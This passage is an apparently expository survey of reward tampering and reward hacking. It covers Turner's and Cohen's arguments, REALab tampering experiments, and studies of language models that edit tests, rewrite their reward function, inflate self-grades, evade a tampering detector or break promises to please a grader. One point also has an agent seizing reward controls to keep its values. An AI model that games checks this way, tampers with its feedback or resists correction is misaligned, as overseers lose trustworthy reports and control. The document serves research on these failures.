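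Suppose the network can either do honest work on the magic box task or hold up a sheet of paper in front of the camera. It holds up the paper with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The weight $\theta$ starts at 0, so $p$ starts at 0.5. Let $\alpha$ be 1 and $b$ be 0.8, the usual reward for honest work. The task lasts one step, so the return is the reward. If the network holds up a sheet marked 0.3, the derivative is 0.5 and the weight becomes (0.3 − 0.8) × 0.5 = −0.25. The probability of holding up the paper falls to 0.44.

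In the earlier example, the same event raised a Bayesian agent's probability for the proximal model from 0.1 to about 0.92, and gave it a reason to cover the camera with a sheet marked 1. Here the event makes the network less likely to touch the camera again. A sheet marked 1 would instead raise the weight by 0.1 and the probability of touching the camera to 0.52. The update depends on the size of the reward, not on whether the number came from the box, the image or a memory cell.

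The network also has to hold up the paper before the reward for doing so can change its weights. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of holding up a sheet marked 1 at each step, there is a 37% chance that it never does so in 1,000 steps.

### Turner's objection

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that networks trained this way will probably not have reward as their main aim. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The essay concerns policy-gradient methods that do not use an explicit model of the environment.

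Turner imagines a person who trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button each time it succeeds. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the success, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Suppose the robot later discovers what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to collect rubbish, so a robot that cares about rubbish in bins has a reason to leave the button alone, much as the realistic chess program kept its utility function.

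A footnote to Turner's essay adds Quintin Pope's point that the robot might still seize the button to stop people from changing its values. People would then lose control of the reward machinery even though the robot had no interest in reward.

A follow-up post from December 2022, *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, bases the objection on the order of events in training. The network acts in a batch of episodes, then a program scores them, and then the algorithm changes the weights. The post compares this to breeding the dogs that sit on command, rather than giving a dog a biscuit for sitting. It concludes that the network will not learn the goal of getting more reward, because it never sees the reward. This conclusion is too strong, because designers can feed the reward to the network as an input, as one reader pointed out, and a network can learn about a scoring program without seeing its scores.

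Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce networks that seek reward, because it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still went right. Going right is neither the distal goal of getting the coin nor the proximal goal of getting a high score, so a network may aim at something that is not on the reward channel at all.

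Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner argues that they require far more exploration than a real agent could survive, since a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. He accepts that AIXI would take over its reward, but denies that trained networks approach AIXI as a limit. Someone who agrees with Turner could therefore accept the claim in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that seizing the reward mechanism is the best way to maximise reward, yet doubt that training produces an agent that tries to maximise it.

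Turner expects trained agents to care about reward somewhat, as some people do, and says the essay does not analyse networks that start out as language models. This omission matters because the text used to train a language model usually includes material about reinforcement learning, so the model can already reason about reward before it receives any. Training can then strengthen that reasoning if it leads to high scores.

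### A score that the network can see

When the hosts of Hear This Idea raised these objections, Cohen returned to his example of unfamiliar video games, where an agent has to learn its goal from something it observes, such as the score. He suggested avoiding the word "reward", because his argument requires only that the agent learn its goal from an observation it can tamper with. For example, a chatbot might aim to hear its user say "perfect", and could achieve this by tampering with the microphone.

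Even with fixed weights, a network can read a score and change its behaviour during a game, which is a good answer to the claim that a network never sees its reward. It doesn't follow that the network aims at the score. An instruction also indicates an agent's goal, but a robot sent to fetch a coin does not get the coin by rewriting the instruction. An agent has more reason to alter a score, because a score both indicates the task and measures success. If some training games had a glitch that raised the displayed score, and the training algorithm used that score, training would favour exploiting the glitch. If none did, a high score and success at the game would always have gone together, and training would not have distinguished a network that aims at the score from one that aims at success.

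A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* (2026) gives some support to Cohen's emphasis on varied tasks. In the model, a network can earn reward through task-specific skills or by reasoning about how the task is graded. Training strengthens whichever approach works, and some of the improvement carries over to similar tasks. If reasoning about grading gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the task-specific skills, training on more varied tasks makes it more likely to dominate, even if it was rare at first. The model assumes that task-specific skills do nothing to improve reasoning about grading, which its author considers unrealistic. Nobody has yet checked the model against real training runs.

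Some evidence suggests that training can push a real network in this direction. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that a language model increasingly favoured hints about reward over direct instructions as training went on, although the researchers could not determine why.

### Evolution and imagined training

Cohen also thinks an agent is unlikely to get far more reward than any person could unless it is trying to. Turner's counterexample is evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and produced people who mostly aim at other things. Cohen replied on Hear This Idea that evolution is a slow and crude optimiser. It can test a behaviour only by having real people live with it, and it has not had time to adapt anyone to sperm banks. By contrast, a reinforcement learning algorithm with a model of the world can train a network on situations that have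 never occurred.

In imagined training, the distinction between distal and proximal models applies to the training algorithm's world model. If the camera has never been covered, this model must predict the reward for covering it with a sheet of paper marked 1 without having seen an example. If the box shows 0.8, a distal model predicts a reward of 0.8, which equals the baseline in the example, so the weight does not change. A proximal model predicts 1, and the weight rises by 0.1, as it would after a real attempt. With a proximal model, the network could therefore learn to cover the camera without ever having done so and without its own hypothesis about where reward comes from.

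Actor-critic methods learn to estimate how much reward a plan will bring. *Reward Function Design* explains that such an agent generally consults this estimate when it plans, and the actual reward only corrects the estimate afterwards. Likewise, people who avoid an addictive drug, as Hibbard does, act on their estimate of the plan rather than the reward it would bring. If an agent's estimate favours a plan to edit its reward function, the correction comes too late, after the plan has succeeded. The post also warns that continued training can fit an agent's motives to its reward so closely that the agent exploits every error in the reward function, including by wireheading.

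### Wanting to win at chess

A critic might say that a chess network simply wants to win at chess. Cohen told Hear This Idea that this means the same as his own description, that the network believes reward comes from winning. He prefers his own because it shows that the network must have an enormous inductive bias, a tendency to favour one explanation over others that fit the same data.

For a network that never tests where its reward comes from, this is only a redescription, but the descriptions imply different behaviour once somebody runs the test. Suppose a Bayesian agent starts with odds of a million to one against the proximal model. Each test with the paper multiplies the odds in favour of that model by 100, so after four tests they are 100 to 1 in its favour. A network with fixed weights and no access to its reward behaves the same way after four tests as before them. A Bayesian agent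 would be equally unaffected only if it had started out certain that the proximal model was false. During training, the network's weights do change in response to a test, but as the single update shows, a low number on the paper can train the network to leave the camera alone.

Cohen's description therefore suits a network that compares explanations of its reward, and he predicts that advanced networks will do so. He expects them to do something like hypothesis testing in their internal computations, because agents that settle on one of several indistinguishable goals will be less capable. In a game like CoinRun, a better player would try going right, try getting the coin, and then do whichever raised its reward. To do this, the player must see its reward after training, and Cohen expects agents that cannot see it to be of limited use in some settings. This is plausible for an agent that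 has to learn unfamiliar games, but less so for one that receives clear instructions, since it can learn what to do without a score.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Cohen's argument also assumes that an advanced agent can form good hypotheses about the origin of its reward. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result that supports part of this assumption. They consider an agent that receives a goal as an input, such as reaching one state and then another, and chooses actions according to the goal and what has happened so far. Let $n$ be the largest number of successive subgoals the agent can handle, and let $\delta$ be its failure rate, so that it achieves each goal at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. Anyone who can query the agent's policy can then work out an estimate $\hat P$ of the true probability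 $P$ that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle 51 subgoals, and about 0.01 if it can handle 5,001.

The proof extracts the probabilities by offering the agent choices between incompatible goals. Suppose a lever opens a door with unknown probability. One could let the agent choose between making the door open on more than 10 of 100 pulls and making it open on 10 or fewer, then repeat the choice with 20, 30 and so on. A capable agent switches from the "more than" goal to the "or fewer" goal near the true frequency, which reveals what its policy implies about the lever.

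Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the recovered models still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. The paper proves that such an agent can be optimal while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

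If the states in this theorem include the camera, the wire and the memory cell, a sufficiently capable agent must have learned how its actions affect them. A network could therefore encode a model of its reward channel even if it never received a reward from that channel. The error bound allows this model to be inaccurate about rare events. For example, if a cell changes by itself with probability 0.001, the model of an agent with 51 subgoals and a failure rate of 0.1 could overestimate that probability several times over.

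But the environment in the theorem contains no reward, so the model is not evidence for either the distal or the proximal account of reward. A robot that wants rubbish in bins and a robot that wants a high number in a memory cell could have identical models of the rubbish and the memory cell. The theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. It also assumes that the agent observes the whole state of the environment, which an agent uncertain about a hidden reward channel does not.

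Even a perfect model of this kind can leave some causal questions open. Richens and colleagues point out that the probabilities of moving from one state to the next generally do not determine which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. If the box and the image always changed together, an agent might predict both perfectly without knowing which causes the other. An action that changes only the image, such as covering the lens, could help the agent find out.

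The theorem requires even less knowledge of the agent itself. The agent's policy is a fixed function outside the environment, which excludes a training algorithm that rewrites it. The environment must allow a route from every state to every other, which excludes an anvil that destroys the agent for good. The goal also comes from outside the environment, whereas in a real machine it would come through a keyboard or a cable that the agent might be able to reach.

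### The last link in the chain

When a network learns by weight updates, the chain of possible reward sources extends beyond a number the network reads. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) describes a coding agent whose actions affect how many tests its program passes. The test results help determine a reward, the reward changes the weights, and the weights determine how the deployed system behaves. A network could aim at any of these links, and its behavior would reveal which one if it had a suitable opportunity.

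| What the network aims at | What it would do if it could |
|---|---|
| The score from the tests | Make the tests report a pass, even if the training algorithm ignored the result |
| The reward stored in the log | Edit the log, even if the edit did not affect training |
| The number used in the update | Overwrite that number, even if the log still showed a low reward |
| The resulting weights | Give up reward if taking it would lead developers to train its present tendencies away |

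Editing only the log leaves the update unchanged, so training does not reinforce such edits. But a network that aims for a high logged reward may still do well in training if it cannot reach the log, because passing the tests raises both the logged reward and the number used in the update. Until somebody gives it access to the log, it would behave just like a network that aims at the update.

Redwood Research describes an experiment that could distinguish the last two aims. Developers truthfully offer a network control of its own training in an isolated system, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A network that aims at reward in the current episode should accept. One that wants to influence the deployed system should refuse, because accepting might persuade the developers not to deploy it. The experiment works only if the network believes the offer. It is unclear what a network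 that aims at reward would do after training, when there is no reward to get. Redwood Research thinks it might act as if training were still going on.

The word "proximal" is hard to apply to the last link, the weight update. In AIXI's equation, the agent that receives a reward is the same agent that chose the action. In policy-gradient training, the update comes after the action and produces a network with slightly different weights. A network whose goal concerned those resulting weights would try to preserve its present tendencies through the update. It would therefore have a reason to control the training process, but reward would matter to it only as a means of controlling what it becomes.

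## Experiments with agents that can reach their own feedback

An experiment can show which link of the reward channel an agent aims at only if the agent can influence that channel. Most simulated worlds prevent this. When an agent plays a video game, the simulator sends the score directly to the training algorithm, and nothing in the game can change it on the way. Such simulators satisfy what *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls the secure-feedback assumption, that the reward an agent observes always equals the true reward. The paper objects that outside a simulator, an agent and its feedback are parts of the same causally connected world. For example, a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings can also influence the user.

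Their alternative separates two jobs that reward usually does at once. The true reward only measures how well the agent did, and the agent never sees it. The agent learns from feedback, which passes through the world and may change on the way:

$$\tilde D_{t+1}=c(S_{t+1},K_t,D_{t+1})$$

Here $K_t$ is what the agent asks its supervisor, $D_{t+1}$ is the supervisor's answer, $S_{t+1}$ is the state of the world, and $\tilde D_{t+1}$ is the answer that reaches the agent. The function $c$ describes any corruption. In the box example, $c$ returns the number on the box unless something covers the lens.

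### Rewards stored in movable blocks

REALab is a three-dimensional simulated world with no separate reward channel. It stores a number as the distance between two blocks, and Kumar and colleagues call the pair a register. At each step, a supervising program moves one block to set the number, and the training algorithm reads the distance. If the agent pushes the block that the program moves, the error lasts one step, but if it pushes the other block, every later reading is wrong too.

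In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several agents on the same main task. The agent collects small apples worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that unlocks when the agent stands on a sensor, and taking it ends the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the number written and the number read ever differed by more than 10.

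| Agent | What it learns from | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learner | The true reward, as read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard learner with a tampering detector | The same, minus a penalty for suspected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval learner | A score for the action it takes, as read from the blocks | 18% | 13.4 |
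| Decoupled approval learner | A score for an action chosen separately, as read from the blocks | 6% | 13.7 |
| Comparison agent | The true reward, through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard learner went straight to the blocks and carried them off, ignoring the apples. Its rate of 78% is approximate because it varied by about 20 points between training runs. The comparison agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its rate of 6% roughly indicates how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from failing to maintain the feedback mechanism.

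The standard learner behaved as an agent with a proximal model would, but it didn't need any model of where its reward came from. Like the rats with electrodes in their brains, it only had to repeat an action that had been rewarded. When the blocks were too far from the apples, the agents did not explore enough to learn that they could tamper, and the researchers had to adjust the distance. A planner like Cohen's might have searched for the blocks.

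### Asking about one action while taking another

The approval learner gets a score for how good each action is, including its long-term consequences, so it maximises only the immediate score and has no reason to cross the room to reach a register. But it still picked up registers it happened to pass while collecting apples.

Decoupled approval also removes that incentive. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It takes one and asks the supervisor to score the other, and training changes only the probability of the action it asked about.

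Suppose the supervisor would give honest work a score of 0.8 and covering the camera 0.3, and covering the camera adds 1 to any score that arrives during that step. An ordinary approval learner receives 0.8 for honest work and 1.3 for covering the camera, so training favours covering it. Now suppose a decoupled learner covers the camera half the time. When it requests feedback on honest work, it receives 0.8 or 1.8 with equal probability, an average of 1.3. When it requests feedback on covering the camera, it receives 0.3 or 1.3, an average of 0.8. Tampering raises both averages by 0.5, so training still favours honest work.

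For policy gradients, the reason is visible in the expected update. Let $k$ be the action the agent asks about, $\delta(k)$ the supervisor's score for it, and $c$ the amount that tampering adds:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\frac{\partial\ln\pi(k)}{\partial\theta}\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\delta(k)\,\frac{\partial\ln\pi(k)}{\partial\theta}\Big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial\ln\pi(k)}{\partial\theta}\Big]$$

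$c$ appears separately on the right-hand side because the action that causes the tampering is independent of $k$. The last factor is zero because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1. Tampering therefore does not change the expected update.

The proof assumes that tampering shifts every score by the same amount. But an agent might persuade its supervisor that covering the camera is a good idea, which would raise only the score for covering it. If the agent covers the camera with probability $p$, and that score rises by 1 whenever it does, the average score for covering is $0.3+p$, which exceeds 0.8 when $p$ is above 0.5. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption violate their assumption, and that no method can learn if tampering can change the feedback in any way.

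The method also needs a supervisor who can judge long-term consequences. In the experiment, the supervisor was a neural network that the researchers had trained using the secure channel, so the agents depended on uncorrupted feedback from before their own training. The result still matters for the choice between distal and proximal quantities. Both approval learners received their scores through the same kind of register, but whether training favoured the supervisor's real opinion or the reading on the blocks depended on which action the algorithm updated, without any change in what the agent believed about its reward.

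Uesato and colleagues also tried to penalise tampering directly. Their detector caught every episode of tampering by a standard learner it had not seen before. But an agent trained against the detector eventually found a way to tamper undetected, and used it in 46% of episodes.

A limit on reward evidently does not protect a task when tampering is an easier way to reach the limit. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tests agents whose reward has an upper limit because it comes from keeping an internal need satisfied. On a grid task called DoorKey, the agents succeeded in 71 of 80 runs when they had no way to tamper, and in 2 of 80 when the researchers added a tamper action. With a penalty of 0.01 per use, too small to outweigh the reward from tampering, they succeeded in 3 of 20. On a harder grid, they succeeded in all 20 runs without the tamper action and in none of 20 with it, although the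 researchers had expected 6 successes with it. As with Majha and colleagues' blue tile, however, the experimenters supplied the means of tampering.

### Language models on the same kind of grid

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned nine small grid tasks from 2017 into text for language models. Some of the tasks have an observed reward, which the agent can earn, and a hidden one, which measures what the designers wanted. In the task most like the sheet of paper, the agent should water tomatoes, but one square makes every tomato look watered to the agent. The observed reward counts the tomatoes that look watered.

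OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden reward of 3.41 on this task. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.01 on both. Çağatan and Zhao consider GPT-5-mini's gap consistent with the model exploiting the altered view. But the gap is weak evidence that the model preferred a proximal quantity. The prompt gave only the grid, the agent's identity and the possible moves, so the model may not have known what the square did or what earned reward.

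Good scores can be just as misleading. Another grid tests whether an agent resists being switched off. A version of Qwen3 that reasons before acting did well, but only because it mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect. When it moved onto the tile and the episode ended, it concluded that it had collected the item.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to maximise the observed reward. This widened the gap between observed and hidden reward, because the models settled on a rewarded behaviour before they found the safe alternative. The training did not include the tomato task, so the results do not show whether models learn to seek out the altered view.

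### Models that grade themselves

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* reports an experiment that changed a single connection between a model and its reward. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, were trained on arithmetic, judging the tone of film reviews and summarising news articles. In two of the conditions, the model answered and then graded its own answer between 0 and 1. Both conditions used the same prompts, but only one used the model's grade as the reward, while the other used an outside measure of accuracy.

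On summaries, the models' grades exceeded their measured accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when it was not. The difference of 0.37 is a better estimate of the effect of controlling the reward than 0.92, because the models were overconfident even when the grade was not the reward. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the excess was only about 0.20 even when the grade was the reward.

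We would expect the policy-gradient update to produce this result whether or not the model represents the reward. The model's accuracy on summaries also stayed low, at around 0.05, but better summaries earned no extra reward in that condition. Mistral-7B kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so grade inflation doesn't always come with low accuracy.

In a further test of what such a model had learned, the experimenters could tell it that an outside examiner now sets the reward, and see whether the grades it writes fall before any more training. The grades would fall if the model was aiming to get reward, but would stay high if it had learned a fixed habit of writing high grades.

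### From easy cheats to the reward program

In 2024 Denison and colleagues looked for tampering that training had never directly rewarded. They trained language models on a series of flawed tasks that allowed cheating, first in simple ways, such as flattering the user, and then in more sophisticated ones. They then gave the models a new task in which the models could rewrite their own reward function, and some did. According to a review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), this happened in less than 1% of trials, but neither retraining the models on honest behaviour nor training them to be harmless removed it completely.

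The models had never received a reward for rewriting the function, so training could not have strengthened that action. They must have carried something over from the earlier tasks, possibly an aim of getting a high score or a looser habit of changing whatever prevents one. The review also cautions that ordinary training may not include any similar sequence of tasks.

### Coding agents and their tests

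Programmers check code with tests, which are short programs that compare the code's output with the right answer. A coding agent can often read the tests and sometimes edit them, so it has much more direct access to its reward machinery than a robot in an office does.

It is usually hard to tell whether an agent passed its tests honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solved this problem by changing the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, a correct program should return 4, but the test only accepts 5. Any agent that passes must have violated the instructions. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests.

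OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks that involved repairing large software projects when a single test result was altered, and 54% when the tests openly contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of the short programming puzzles with one altered result. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including writing programs that recognised the tests and treated them as special cases.

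Small changes in the conditions made a large difference:

| Change | Effect on how often models cheated |
|---|---|
| Stricter instructions to stop and report faulty tests, on puzzles | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% |
| An option to hand the task to a person, on large projects | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, and OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12% |
| Several attempts, with feedback after each failure, on large projects | The average over all models rose from 33% to 38% |
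| Hiding the tests, on large projects | Nearly zero, though the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks |

The effect of the instructions shows that GPT-5 was not trying to make the tests pass by any means possible. It may have stopped because it understood what the user wanted or because it expected a stricter grader. The instructions changed both its understanding and its expectation, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

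More recent benchmarks report lower rates in other conditions. *OWE-Bench* (2026) gave fourteen models long engineering tasks and found attempts to exploit the evaluation in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%). The highest rate for any model was 5.3%. Some agents altered parts of the evaluation they could reach, but this never raised a score because the final check used its own clean copy of the code. These agents may have been mistaken about which parts determined the score, or may have aimed at something more proximal than the score.

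*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found that the task largely determines whether an agent cheats and the model determines how. On one set of mathematics problems, no agent cheated in any run. On other tasks, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 averaged 1.6 and 0.8 instances of cheating per run. In 22 of their 24 instances, they wrote training examples based on the test questions they had failed. This raises the score without altering how it is measured, so it is reward hacking but not tampering. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) is a benchmark designed to distinguish the two. Agents can edit the evaluation script, and the benchmark records changes to it as a separate outcome.

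### Separating the possible aims

An agent that edits a test may want the tests in its folder to pass, its recorded score to be high, or whatever grades its work to approve. These aims lead to the same action as long as editing the test makes it pass, passing raises the score, and the grader relies on the score. The agent might also believe that the user wants the edit.

To tell whether an agent is pursuing the recorded score, the grader's approval or what the user wants, an experiment has to make these differ, one at a time, and make sure the agent knows that they do. Suppose the user has forbidden edits to the tests. In one version of the task, the edited tests determine the recorded score, but the grader also reads the code and disapproves of edits. In another, a clean copy of the tests determines the score, so edits have no effect on it, but the grader approves of them.

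| What the agent aims at | Edits raise the score, but the grader disapproves | Edits do not affect the score, but the grader approves |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the tests in its folder | Edits | Edits |
| A high recorded score | Edits | Does not edit |
| The grader's approval | Does not edit | Edits |
| What the user asked for | Does not edit | Does not edit |

Each aim gives a different pair of results. An agent that edits the tests in both versions might have no aim, only a habit of editing that training has strengthened. The experimenters could check this by giving the agent a task in which editing makes the tests fail.

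*OWE-Bench* kept its final check separate from the agents' files, but its agents could not see how their work would be graded. We learn less from an agent that edits a test without knowing whether the edit will affect its grade than from one that edits the test knowing it won't.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) came closer to the experiment in the table in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They changed what language models believed about a grader and observed what else changed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy's documents said that the grader prefers one style of code and the company's leadership prefers another, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the models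 had no examples of behaviour to imitate.

The experiment needs both parties. When the documents described only one party's wishes, models often inferred that the others wanted the same thing, so a model that wanted to please its users might follow the grader's style for their sake. Setting the parties against each other removes this explanation. The researchers measured the effect as a difference in log-odds:

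$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

Here $R_1$ is how often the model shows a given behavior when it believes the grader prefers that behavior, and $R_2$ is how often it does so when it believes the other party prefers it. A positive $\Delta$ means that the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the other party's.

In one test, a model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish its task. Højmark and colleagues tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when it believed the reverse. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The gap in log-odds grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. The late version had broken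 its promise nearly as often before it read the documents that gave it these beliefs, so the larger change was the fall to 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

The researchers also tested two models that had learned to edit the test files when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. In choosing between two equivalent ways to build a list in code, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version that edited tests shifted by 86 points. Kimi K2.5 shifted by 2 points before that training and 15 after it.

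This helps with the puzzle about edited tests. If the gpt-oss model had learned only to make tests pass, its preferences about lists should not have become more sensitive to the grader. Training seems to have given it a more general tendency to do what it believes the grader wants. The evidence for Kimi is weaker. Kimi may have learned a narrower habit, or the documents may have affected it less because they described the grader and leadership of OpenAI, a different company from the one that made Kimi.

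Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers also note that the evidence about o3 comes from one training run, that most of the tasks are short, and that a model's idea of a grader may not match the one in the documents. The method also does not distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights.

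The method also does not separate the grader's verdict from the number the computer stores. The researchers could extend it with documents about a fault that makes the training system record the opposite of every verdict. A model that aims at approval would behave as before, while one that aims at the stored number would do whatever the grader dislikes.

Developers have begun to look for related signs inside their models. Højmark and colleagues summarise Anthropic's system cards, the reports published with its models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned one. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. The representation therefore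 helped the model earn reward, but this does not show what the model was aiming for. A model that aimed to do its task well could also use the grader's standards as a guide.

### Where the experimenters put the reward

In all these experiments, the experimenters decided in advance which number was the reward. REALab goes furthest towards making the feedback channel part of the world, but once the training algorithm has read the distance between the blocks, it stores the result in ordinary computer memory that the agents cannot reach. The agents also cannot alter their own code or internal activity, so Kumar and colleagues describe the platform as partially embedded.

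They contrast it with Botworld, a simulated world from 2014 in which everything is a register. Agents there are made of the same parts as their surroundings, so there is no sharp boundary between agent and environment. To measure tampering in Botworld, an experimenter would still have to choose a register and call its contents the reward. The measurement would therefore include a fixed interface, even though Botworld itself has none.

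The boundary of the feedback mechanism can also be unclear. Kumar and colleagues imagine an assistant that enlarges the text on its user's screen. This helps the user read, but it may also hide part of the survey in which the user rates the assistant. Whether the assistant has done its job or tampered with its feedback depends on whether the screen is classified as part of the feedback mechanism.

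The argument about the bear cub and the fish depends on the claim that the computer that stores an agent's rewards is part of the agent's environment. This is hard to dispute as a statement about hardware, since even the score in a board game has to exist in some sensor or set of transistors. The experiments suggest that it matters in practice when an agent's actions can reach that hardware. When designers hid the tests or kept a clean copy of the checking code, models cheated much less often or gained nothing by tampering. Kumar and colleagues likewise think many current uses of reinforcement learning are secure because they keep the agent's actions well away from its feedback, but expect more capable agents to find more ways to reach it.

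The bear-cub argument also predicts that an agent that has never tampered could work out how its reward reaches it and change its behaviour accordingly. In rare cases, Denison and colleagues' models rewrote a reward function without ever having been rewarded for doing so. The o3 results are stronger evidence that knowledge alone can change a model's behaviour, because o3 acted differently after reading documents about a grader, without any reward for the new behaviour. But the documents described the grader's preferences, not the memory that holds the score, and o3 had no opportunity to seize that memory or defend it against people.
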